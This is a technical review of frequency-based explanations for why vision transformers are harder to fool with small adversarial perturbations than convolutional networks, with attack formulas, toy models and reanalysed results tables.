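# Frequency-spectrum explanations of the difference in adversarial sensitivity between vision transformers and convolutional networks

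## What the frequency explanation claims

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a neural network give the wrong output. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that people can't distinguish from the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for such altered inputs and reported that an example made for one network often fools another network trained on different images.

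Convolutional networks were the standard image classifiers when vision transformers became a serious alternative in 2020. During 2021, several research groups found transformers harder to fool with small perturbations. One explanation is that transformers depend less on fine texture and sharp edges (high spatial frequencies), and that adversarial perturbations work mainly through this kind of content. If so, transformers should still be vulnerable to coarse, smooth perturbations.

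### Attacks, size limits and robust accuracy

An attack needs a size limit, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by substituting a different picture. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The attacker must keep a norm of $\delta$, a measure of its overall size, at or below some value $\epsilon$. The L-infinity norm, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single entry, so limiting it allows slight changes to every pixel. The L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary Euclidean length, and limiting it allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

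Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack available to someone who uses only gradients, works out which way to nudge each pixel value to raise the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer), takes a small step that way, and pulls the image back inside the limit if it has gone over. It then repeats the step many times:

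$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true label, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back inside the limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the same attack with a single step as large as the limit allows.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with a method that searches for the smallest successful perturbation and another that queries the network without using gradients. It is designed to catch cases where plain PGD fails without warning, because the step size is badly chosen or the network's gradients round to zero, and makes the network look more robust than it is.

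Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given size. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it but not raise it. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from published papers, they got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in nearly every case. The same problem affects comparisons between architectures. If PGD worked badly on transformers in particular, they would look more robust than they are.

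### The three architectures

A convolutional network slides the same small learned filters across the whole image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. Because each layer combines only neighbouring values, information from distant parts of the image comes together gradually, over many layers. Most of the convolutional networks in this literature are ResNets, such as the 50-layer ResNet-50.

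A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. A 224 × 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Self-attention then compares every token with every other, converts the comparisons into weights, and replaces each token with a weighted sum of all the tokens. The weights depend on the image, and any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. In a name like ViT-B/16, B means "base" size and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

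MLP-Mixer uses patches like a vision transformer, but instead of attention it mixes tokens with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a stack of learned linear layers whose weights stay the same for every image. This makes it a useful control. If Mixer behaves like a transformer, the patches may be responsible. If it behaves like a convolutional network, attention may explain why the transformer differs.

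### Spatial frequency

In a photograph of a brick house under an evening sky, the sky brightens slowly towards the horizon, completing perhaps half a cycle over the height of the picture. The bricks and mortar lines alternate perhaps forty times over the same height. Measured in cycles per image, the sky is low-frequency and the brickwork is high-frequency content. An image 224 pixels across can hold at most 112 cycles in that direction, a pattern in which every other pixel is dark.

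The discrete Fourier transform splits any image into waves of this kind. For a square image of width $N$ with brightness $f(x,y)$ at column $x$ and row $y$, it computes

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i (ux+vy)/N}.$$

Each coefficient $F(u,v)$ is a complex number that describes the wave completing $u$ cycles across the image and $v$ cycles down it. Its magnitude is the wave's strength, and its phase gives the position of the crests. The transform loses no information, so a researcher can set some coefficients to zero and transform the rest back into an image. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies and gives a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones and leaves outlines and texture. The discrete cosine transform is similar but uses only cosine waves, so its coefficients are real numbers with no separate phase.

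In photographs of ordinary scenes, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so waves at 50 cycles per image have about a tenth of the amplitude of waves at 5. A perturbation of fixed size is therefore small compared with the image's low-frequency content, but may match or exceed its high-frequency content.

Faint content can still help a classifier. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes networks trained and tested on heavily filtered pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy stayed above 30% even when low-pass filtering made the pictures look like simple globs of colour. The high-pass pictures also contained features that helped classification, though they were so faint that the researchers had to rescale them to make them visible.

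### Where the explanation came from

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs with ResNets on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used FGSM and eight-step PGD attacks, with an L-infinity limit of one grey level. Among networks trained only on the 1.3 million images of standard ImageNet, the transformers were more robust than ResNets of equivalent size, by a wider margin under PGD than under FGSM. Among networks first trained on a collection ten times larger, the ResNets did better against FGSM and the transformers against PGD, so even this early study did not find transformers more robust in every case.

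The advantage also applies only to small perturbations. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights, remain extremely effective against transformers.

The frequency explanation came from Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. Earlier work had found that convolutional networks learn high-frequency patterns that people can barely see but that correlate with the labels. These patterns raise accuracy on clean images but are easy to disturb. Shao and colleagues proposed that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks and MLP-Mixer because they learn fewer of these patterns. To test this, they generated perturbations with PGD, then kept only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part. Transformers resisted the high-frequency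 part much better than the other networks did. In the first-layer feature maps they displayed, edges and lines stood out in the ResNets but were hard to find in ViT-B/16.

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, filtered the clean images instead of the perturbations. As they removed more high frequencies, accuracy fell more sharply for convolutional networks than for ViTs. They called their attempt at an explanation limited and acknowledged that, with publicly available models, it is nearly impossible to rule out factors other than architecture.

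The same paper offers another explanation that does not involve frequency. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks to distinguish just two images, a vertical and a horizontal black stripe on grey. They then used an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools a network. The perturbations it found had an L2 norm of 12.55 for the convolutional network, 25.06 for a fully connected network and 27.82 for a ViT. The perturbation for the convolutional network repeated the wrong stripe all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network put a single stripe in the centre. A convolutional network responds to a stripe wherever it lies, and Benz and colleagues suggested that this shift-invariance accounts for part of its weakness. The evidence is limited because the networks were trained on only two images, and Benz and colleagues described the link as vague.

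Other explanations had been proposed by then. *Patch-Fool* mentions a conjecture that ViTs are less affected by local disturbances because they capture global interactions between patches. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that a ViT's loss rises more slowly during a PGD attack than a comparable convolutional network's, and suggests that an attacker must disturb almost the entire frequency spectrum to fool the ViT. This suggestion also concerns frequency, but it is based on how much of the spectrum an attack must cover, whereas Shao and colleagues' claim is based on ViTs' low dependence on fine detail.

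### The argument in four premises

The frequency explanation needs four separate claims, which its supporters rarely list in one place.

1. **Transformers rely less on high frequencies than convolutional networks.** Reliance on a band is the accuracy on clean images that a network loses when a filter removes that band.
2. **Lower reliance means lower sensitivity.** Sensitivity to a band is how much the output or the accuracy changes when someone adds a perturbation of fixed size in that band.
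3. **Standard attacks do their damage mainly through high frequencies.** "Standard" here means PGD and its relatives, with a limit on pixel changes and no restriction on frequency.
4. **The difference comes from the architecture, not the training.**

*Conclusion:* transformers resist standard attacks better than convolutional networks do.

*Corollary:* attacks confined to low frequencies should shrink the transformers' advantage, or reverse it.

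A direct test of premise 1 is to filter the same clean images at the same cut-off and compare how much accuracy each network loses. The premise fails if transformers lose as much as convolutional networks that had similar accuracy on the unfiltered images. The starting accuracies should be similar because a network that starts at 83% can lose more percentage points than one that starts at 70%.

Premise 2 could be false, though it can look like a truism. Filtering out a band removes what natural images contain there, which at high frequencies is very little, whereas a perturbation adds something that natural images do not contain. A network could therefore perform almost as well without high frequencies and still fail badly when an attacker adds a faint high-frequency pattern. Such networks would be evidence against the premise. The premise matters because Benz and colleagues measured reliance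 while Shao and colleagues measured sensitivity, so their results support one another only if reliance and sensitivity go together.

The size limit in PGD applies to pixel values and does not favor any frequency. If the damage comes mainly from high frequencies, as premise 3 claims, the reason must lie in the steps PGD takes and in the gradients of the network under attack, so the premise could hold for one architecture and not for another. To test it, one can split a finished perturbation against a convolutional network into its low-frequency and high-frequency parts and apply each separately. If the low-frequency part alone causes most of the errors, the premise is probably wrong. A plot of the perturbation's energy by frequency is weaker evidence, because most of the energy could be in one band while another band causes most of the harm.

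The founding studies were least able to check premise 4. Shao and colleagues used public checkpoints that different designers had tuned separately, reasoning that any common training recipe might favour some networks over others. This was reasonable, but it means their comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Their main ViTs were pre-trained on 14 million images before the final training on ImageNet, while most of their convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet. Early findings conflict on whether this difference matters. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pre-training on larger collections improved adversarial robustness, whereas Shao and colleagues found that convolutional networks pre-trained on as many as 940 million images were no more robust than ones without pre-training. Self-attention offers a possible mechanism for premise 4, since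 it averages over tokens and may smooth away fine detail. Evidence against the premise would be a difference that vanished under matched training (the same data, augmentation, optimiser and schedule for both networks), or a single architecture whose reliance on high frequencies varied widely with the training recipe.

The corollary's prediction of a smaller advantage for transformers follows fairly directly, because a low-frequency attack cannot use the band in which convolutional networks are supposed to be weak. Its prediction of a reversal is less secure. A reversal requires transformers to be more sensitive to low frequencies than convolutional networks are, and that claim is not among the four premises. A network that depends less on fine detail is not necessarily more sensitive to coarse changes.

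*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) takes up the stronger version of the explanation. It argues that earlier comparisons may have been biased, because popular gradient attacks tend to perturb high frequencies and so might fool convolutional networks more easily. It therefore introduces an attack that can alter an image's Fourier coefficients as well as its pixels, to look for perturbations that hurt transformers more. If low-frequency attacks did not reduce the transformers' advantage, that would count against the explanation as a whole, though it would not show which premise was wrong.

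## Reliance, sensitivity and perturbation spectrum: three different measurements

Papers on this subject call networks "biased towards" or "sensitive to" certain frequencies based on different kinds of experiments. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, wrote that the field still had no rigorous, shared definition of frequency sensitivity. The differences between the experiments matter here because premise 2, that lower reliance means lower sensitivity, links the results of two of them.

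Let $B$ be a band of frequencies, and let $P_B$ be the operation that keeps only the part of an image or perturbation inside that band. For clean test images $x$, reliance on $B$ is

$$R(B)=\mathrm{Acc}(x)-\mathrm{Acc}(x-P_Bx).$$

Sensitivity to $B$, for a perturbation $\delta$ of size $\epsilon$ that lies wholly inside the band, is

$$S(B,\epsilon)=\mathrm{Acc}(x)-\mathrm{Acc}(x+\delta),\qquad P_B\delta=\delta,\quad \|\delta\|=\epsilon.$$

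The result depends on whether $\delta$ is random or comes from an attack. The perturbation spectrum is the share of a finished adversarial perturbation's energy that falls in each band:

$$E(B)=\frac{\|P_B\delta^*\|_2^2}{\|\delta^*\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\delta^*$ is whatever the attack produced. No accuracy appears in this formula.

### A two-band illustration

An invented classifier with only two inputs makes the relation between these quantities easy to calculate. The image has a low-frequency amplitude $x_L=10$ and a high-frequency amplitude $x_H=1$, and the classifier computes

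$$\text{score}=w_Lx_L+w_Hx_H.$$

The answer is correct as long as the score is above zero. The smallest L2 change that reduces the score to zero is opposite in direction to the weights and has length $\text{score}/\sqrt{w_L^2+w_H^2}$. If the attacker may change only one band, the smallest change has length equal to the score divided by that band's weight. Model A has weights (1, 3) and Model B has weights (1.25, 0.5).

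| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the intact image | 13 | 13 |
| Score without the high band | 10 | 12.5 |
| Smallest change that brings the score to zero | 4.11 | 9.66 |
| Same, using the low band only | 13 | 10.4 |
| Same, using the high band only | 4.33 | 26 |
| High-band share of the smallest change's energy | 90% | 14% |

Model B loses less than A when a filter removes the high band, and an attacker needs a much larger high-band change to fool it. B is harder to fool than A overall but easier to fool through low frequencies. The explanation predicts both differences between a transformer (here B) and a convolutional network (here A).

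The second prediction holds here partly because both models have the same score, so B needs more weight on the low band to make up for having less on the high one. A real network can put less weight on the high band without putting more on the low one.

The perturbation spectra also differ, because the smallest change is always proportional to the weights. The same attack therefore produces a mostly high-frequency perturbation on A and a mostly low-frequency one on B.

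### Filtering clean images

To measure reliance, a researcher applies a low-pass or high-pass filter to each test image and runs the unchanged network on the result. Repeating this at many cut-offs gives a curve of accuracy against frequency.

Cut-offs from different papers are often not comparable. The low-pass filter in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* keeps a square of coefficients centred on the lowest frequency, whose width is the "bandwidth". On a 224-pixel image, a bandwidth of 45 keeps waves of up to 22 cycles in each direction, about 4% of all coefficients. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, instead measure distance from the lowest frequency, so a cut-off of 45 keeps a circle with a radius of 45 cycles, about 13% of the coefficients. Their scale runs to 159 rather than 112 because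 a diagonal wave can have a high frequency in both directions at once.

Retraining a network on the filtered images instead measures how much useful information the band contains. At a low-pass cut-off of 10, for example, Zhang, Luo and colleagues report 4.6% accuracy for a network trained on ordinary images and 52.0% for one retrained on filtered images. Part of the first network's drop in accuracy presumably occurs because heavily filtered images look unfamiliar to it. A reliance curve includes this effect along with the loss of information.

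### Adding waves and random noise

The Fourier heat map, which *A Fourier Perspective* uses to measure sensitivity one frequency at a time, takes five steps:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and build a pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains only that wave. Its Fourier transform has at most two non-zero coefficients, at $(i,j)$ and at the mirror-image position, because the coefficients of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs.
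2. Scale the pattern to an L2 norm of 1.
3. Add it to a test image as $X+rvU_{i,j}$, where $v$ is the chosen size and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Treat each colour channel independently.
4. Record the network's error rate over many images.
5. Repeat for every frequency and colour each point of a grid by its error rate, with the lowest frequency in the centre.

The size $v$ was 4 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 15.7 for ImageNet. If each channel of a 224 × 224-pixel image receives a wave of norm 15.7, a typical pixel value changes by about 18 grey levels out of 255. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' attacks could change a pixel value by at most one level. The same method can be applied to a layer inside a network by recording how far the layer's output moves, $\|z_h(X)-z_h(\widetilde{X}_{i,j})\|$, instead of the error rate.

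Band-limited noise tests many frequencies at once. The researcher draws independent Gaussian noise for every pixel, filters it to the chosen band, rescales it to a fixed norm (8 in the CIFAR-10 experiments) and adds it to the image. The rescaling has to come after the filtering, or wider bands would receive larger perturbations.

Krishnamachari and colleagues use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of added patterns. They prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient equals the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients if the transform preserves lengths. One backward pass through the network therefore gives the local effect of every frequency. They average the colour channels, sum the squared magnitudes in rings around the lowest frequency, and divide each sum by the total.

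This division removes the gradient's overall size, so two networks can have identical profiles even if one has gradients ten times larger in every band. The profile can show which frequencies matter most to a network, but not whether a transformer is less sensitive to high frequencies than a ResNet in absolute terms.

### What random noise leaves out

An attacker chooses the most harmful perturbation available, and random noise is almost always far less harmful. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that, for an image with $d$ numbers, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial one to change the label. The proof requires the boundary between classes to be nearly flat around the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the factor is close to 390.

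They also considered attackers who can only combine $m$ randomly chosen directions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the unrestricted one. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, that factor is 10. Searching a small part of the space can therefore find perturbations far smaller than the random noise needed for a successful attack.

The number of directions in each band also distorts comparisons between bands. For a linear classifier whose weights in band $B$ form a vector $w_B$ with $m$ entries, random noise of size $\epsilon$ typically moves the score by $\epsilon\|w_B\|/\sqrt{m}$, but the worst perturbation of that size moves it by $\epsilon\|w_B\|$. If random noise of the same size does equal damage in a band of 100 coefficients and a band of 10,000, an attack of fixed size moves the score ten times as far in the larger band. High-frequency bands usually contain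 many more coefficients than low-frequency ones, so equal-norm noise can understate how vulnerable the high-frequency bands are to attack. The two-band illustration does not show this problem because each of its bands has only one coefficient.

A high error rate on a heat map means that even a pattern chosen without knowledge of the network causes mistakes. A low error rate means only that one wave, in the position tested, does little harm to most images. An experiment's label does not always match what it measures. For example, *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "frequency adversarial test", but its perturbations are filtered Gaussian noise of equal size, so it measures average-case sensitivity.

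### Attacks confined to a band

Worst-case sensitivity requires an attack that searches inside the band. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, put the filter inside the attack's objective. At every step they take the discrete cosine transform of the perturbation, multiply it by a mask of zeros and ones, transform it back, and add the result to the image. The attack then follows the gradient

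$$\nabla_\delta J\big(x+\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta),y\big),$$

where $J$ is the classification loss. Components outside the band cannot change this loss, so the attack has to find a perturbation that works without them.

Any mask also leaves the attacker fewer directions to search. To separate this effect from that of frequency, Sharma and colleagues compared masks that kept low, middle or high frequencies with one that kept random coefficients. The low-frequency mask gave higher attack success rates than the others, so the smaller search space could not explain its effectiveness.

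Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, instead optimized the perturbation's low-frequency coefficients directly. Their method takes the cosine transform of the pixel gradient and discards the high-frequency entries. With one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, the attack still fooled the network on every image. The mean squared size of the perturbation was about 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, which is a factor of about 1.6 in L2 norm. Fawzi and colleagues' formula gives an L2 factor of 8 for the same number of random directions. The comparison is rough because the attack may not find the smallest perturbation, but the low band was clearly much more useful to the attacker than its number of coefficients would suggest.

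An L-infinity limit makes it harder to keep a perturbation inside a frequency band. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' F-PGD masks the gradient at each step, then applies PGD's usual sign and clipping operations. Because these operations act on each pixel separately, they spread energy back into frequencies that the mask had removed. A variant, F-PGD-L, drops both operations and scales the masked gradient so that the average pixel change equals the step size. This keeps the perturbation inside the band but relaxes the limit on individual pixels. Staying inside the band is easier with an L2 limit, because shrinking a perturbation does not change its mix of frequencies.

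### Filtering a finished perturbation

Shao and colleagues instead applied the mask once, after ordinary PGD had finished:

$$x_{\text{freq}}=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{pgd}}-x_0)\odot M\big)+x_0.$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $x_{\text{pgd}}$ is PGD's altered copy, $M$ is the mask, and DCT and IDCT are the cosine transform and its inverse. Filtering a finished perturbation is a weaker test of a frequency band than running an attack restricted to that band. PGD optimized the perturbation with all its frequencies present and did not re-optimize it after the filter removed some of them. The filter also reduces the perturbation's L2 norm, and the formula does not scale the remainder back up.

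Models A and B show the size of the effect. Give the attacker an L2 limit of 4 and compare how far each procedure lowers the score:

| | Low band, filtered afterwards | Low band, optimised inside | High band, filtered afterwards | High band, optimised inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.26 | 4 | 11.38 | 12 |
| Model B | 4.64 | 5 | 0.74 | 2 |

Filtering the perturbation after the attack makes A look nearly immune to low frequencies, though an attack designed for that band does three times as much damage. Filtering also exaggerates the difference between the models. In the high band, A's score falls 15 times as far as B's when the perturbation is filtered afterwards, and 6 times as far when the attack is designed for the band. This happens because the band's weight affects the filtered result twice. It determines how much of the perturbation PGD puts in the band, and then how much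 damage that part does.

A filtered perturbation that still fools a network proves that the network is vulnerable in that frequency band, but a failure is inconclusive because a better attack in the same band might have succeeded. Shao and colleagues' finding that transformers resist the high-frequency part of a perturbation therefore does not show how transformers would respond to an attack optimised for high frequencies.

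The two blocks also differ in size. The low-frequency block has 32 × 32 coefficients and the high-frequency block has 192 × 192, which is 36 times as many. Together they omit about a quarter of the spectrum, the waves that are coarse in one direction and finer in the other. Comparing one network's results under the two masks therefore gives little evidence about which frequencies are more harmful at equal perturbation size, although comparing two networks under the same mask is reasonable.

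*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filters the whole adversarial image, which removes image content and perturbation together. As the filter admits more frequencies, accuracy rises to a peak and then declines. The rise is consistent with useful content returning and the decline with the perturbation returning, so the curve combines reliance and sensitivity.

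### Measuring the spectrum

To obtain a perturbation spectrum, one runs an attack, subtracts each clean image from its adversarial copy, and takes the Fourier transform of the difference. *A Fourier Perspective* averages the magnitude of each coefficient over the images on which the attack succeeded. It also warns that the spectrum depends on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, so even one network has no single perturbation spectrum.

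The way a perturbation's spectrum is summarised can also change how it appears. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency coefficient of a 224×224 image looks evenly distributed on a two-dimensional map. But only about 20% of the coefficients lie within 56 cycles of the centre, so about 80% of the energy is above that frequency, and a reader could also describe the perturbation as mostly high-frequency.

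Other measures compare the perturbation with the image. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) split the clean and adversarial images into bands with wavelet packets, which repeatedly divide an image into coarser and finer parts. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the two images in each band and treat lower similarity as a larger perturbation. A change of size 1 at right angles to the image's own content gives a similarity of 0.995 where that content has size 10 and 0.707 where it has size 1, although the change's absolute energy is the same in both cases. Since natural images have little high-frequency content, this measure tends to give high-frequency changes more prominence than a plot of absolute energy does.

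### Low reliance without low sensitivity

Model C has weights (1.3, 3), and its image has amplitudes (10, 0), so the image has no high-frequency content. The score is again 13. Filtering out high frequencies changes nothing, so the model's reliance on them for this image is zero. Yet a high-band change of 4.33 brings the score to zero, as for Model A. The smallest change across both bands that does so is 3.98, so C is slightly easier to fool than A despite its lower reliance.

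This happens because reliance depends on the product $w_Hx_H$, while sensitivity depends on $w_H$ alone. Ordinary training may leave the unused weight in place, because when $x_H$ is zero, changing $w_H$ doesn't affect the score of a clean image and so doesn't change the classification loss.

Testing transformers and convolutional networks on the same images does not establish premise 2 when a band has several coefficients. If each band had one coefficient and the images had some content in both bands, the model that lost less score after filtering would have to have the smaller weight. But suppose the high band has two coefficients, and the image contains only the first, with amplitude 1. Removing the band lowers the score by 0.5 for a model with high-band weights (0.5, 3) and by 1 for a model with weights (1, 1). The lengths of the two weight vectors are 3.04 and 1.41, so the model with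 half the reliance is more than twice as sensitive.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues report a case like Model C in a real network. Removing all frequencies above 105 left its accuracy at 72.8%, compared with 73.2% at the widest cut-off. Attacking those frequencies with F-PGD reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. Some of the damage may have come from energy that the sign and clipping operations spread into lower frequencies. Even so, the small drop in accuracy when these frequencies were removed did not predict the large drop under attack.

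Benz and colleagues' filtering results therefore cannot establish that ViTs are less sensitive to high frequencies. Testing this requires attacking both architectures with perturbations optimised within the high-frequency band, under the same limit on perturbation size.

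## What filtering experiments show for transformers, convolutional networks and MLP-Mixer

The original studies, by Benz et al. and Shao et al., tested public checkpoints, mostly from the first years of vision transformers, so their results may not hold for these architectures in general.

### Accuracy on filtered photographs

Benz and colleagues tested premise 1 directly by filtering 1,000 clean, ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They tested ViT-B/16, the larger ViT-L/16, two Mixers, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, as well as versions of both ResNets pre-trained on 940 million public images with hashtags.

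The convolutional networks lost accuracy fastest under low-pass filtering, and the pre-trained ResNet-50 is the clearest case. It scored 96.3% on unfiltered photographs, against 89.3% for ViT-L/16, and lost its lead only when the filter became narrow. The ResNet would have stayed ahead if both networks had lost the same proportion of their accuracy, so its higher starting point doesn't explain the change. Its pre-training set was far larger than the ViT's 14 million images, so a shortage of data doesn't explain it either.

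High-pass filtering reversed the order, and the ViTs' accuracy fell fastest. Premise 1 therefore holds for these checkpoints, because the ViTs relied less on fine detail than the ResNets did. They also relied more on coarse structure, which the premise does not require.

The paper's summary of these curves says that ViTs rely more on low frequencies, but then apparently mistakenly describes convolutional networks as "more biased towards low-frequency features" too. The second "low" should almost certainly be "high", since the paper's introduction describes convolutional networks as biased towards high-frequency features. Benz, Zhang and colleagues describe them the same way in the earlier workshop version of the study, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, which doesn't contain the faulty clause.

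The same paper's results on ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet's test photographs with added blur, noise, weather effects and other damage, provide a rough check. ViT-B/16 and the pre-trained ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on intact ImageNet (81.4% and 81.2%), but on the damaged images the ViT scored 58.9% and the ResNet 52.0%. The ViTs' advantage was larger for zoom blur and snow than for Gaussian noise. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so the blur result is what one would expect if ViTs differ from ResNets more in how much they rely on fine detail than in their average-case sensitivity to it. The snow result fits less well, because snowflakes also add detail.

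### Accuracy under filtered perturbations

Shao and colleagues attacked each network with 40 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, then tested the low-frequency part, the high-frequency part and the whole of each perturbation. The table gives accuracy in percent for an L-infinity limit of 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Network | No attack | Low-frequency part | High-frequency part | Whole perturbation |
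|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

The last column is unreliable for Mixer and ConvNeXt. From 0.001 to 0.01, the whole-perturbation figures that Shao and colleagues list for these two networks in the frequency experiment match their AutoAttack results, not their PGD results. The discrepancy is large at 0.001, where PGD leaves ConvNeXt-S at 42.4% accuracy but the frequency experiment lists 15.9%. It barely matters at 0.01, where PGD leaves Mixer at 0.4% and ConvNeXt at 0.0%. The other two columns also deserve some caution for these networks, because it is unclear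 which attack produced the perturbations that were filtered.

The comparison between ViT-B/16 and the ResNet doesn't have this problem. The low-frequency part of the perturbation lowers their accuracy by about the same amount, 20 and 19 percentage points. The high-frequency part leaves the ViT with 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet with 3.3%. Shao and colleagues based their explanation on this difference.

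Much of the attack on the ViTs must lie outside the high-frequency part of the perturbation, because keeping only that part raises accuracy from 0.9% to 33.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 1.8% to 47.5% for ViT-L/16. The ResNet gains only three points. The 27% of coefficients that this filter discards include some outside the low-frequency part, but the low-frequency part alone, with 2% of the coefficients, lowers ViT-L/16's accuracy by 29 points, nearly as much as the 32 points it loses to the high-frequency part.

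Whether ViTs are more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations than convolutional networks depends on the convolutional network. ViT-B/16 loses three times as many points as ConvNeXt-S to the low-frequency part of the perturbation, but about as many as the ResNet in the table. An attack designed for low frequencies could rank the models differently.

### Where the robustness difference actually lies

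At a limit of 0.01, the unfiltered perturbation defeats every network, so there is no difference in robustness for the filtered results to explain. The difference appears at a limit of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, where AutoAttack leaves ViT-B/16 with 39.8% accuracy and the ResNet with 13.2%.

Shao and colleagues claimed that robustness correlates highly with how much a network learns high-frequency features. Their published figures allow a simple check of this claim at this smaller size. The next table shows how much accuracy drops from clean images to attacked ones, first for the high-frequency part of the perturbation and then for AutoAttack, which has no frequency filter.

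| Network | Points lost to the high-frequency part | Points lost to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 6.3 | 32.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.8 | 29.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.4 | 35.9 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 17.2 | 39.3 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem | 21.1 | 56.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 23.9 | 61.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 29.6 | 66.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 29.9 | 64.4 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 30.5 | 67.2 |
| ResNet50, pre-trained on 940 million images | 35.9 | 73.1 |

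The networks are in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Without the pure ViTs, the other seven networks are also in the same order except for one swap between neighbours, so the pattern does not come only from the contrast between pure ViTs and everything else.

The low-frequency part of the perturbation offers a partial check on whether fragile networks are simply sensitive to any large part of an attack, whatever its frequency. At the same limit, it lowers every network's accuracy by 1 to 4.5 points, and the three ViTs and Mixer, the most robust networks overall, lose the most. The low-frequency part is a small piece of the perturbation, and with 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two could be chance. Still, the results don't suggest that fragile networks are more sensitive to every part of an attack.

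Among these ten networks, sensitivity to the high-frequency part correlates very closely with vulnerability. This is the best evidence for the frequency explanation in the founding studies, stronger than the large-perturbation figures that Shao and colleagues emphasised. But it is only a correlation, and the ten checkpoints differ in size, data and training recipe.

### Hybrids and ConvNeXt

Several networks in the tables combine transformer and convolutional designs. The ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem first passes the image through convolutional layers, then divides the resulting feature maps, rather than the image itself, into tokens. T2T-ViT ("tokens-to-token") repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the main transformer layers so that it can learn local structure. ConvNeXt is a 2022 convolutional network with features taken from transformers, including patch-like input processing and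 larger filters.

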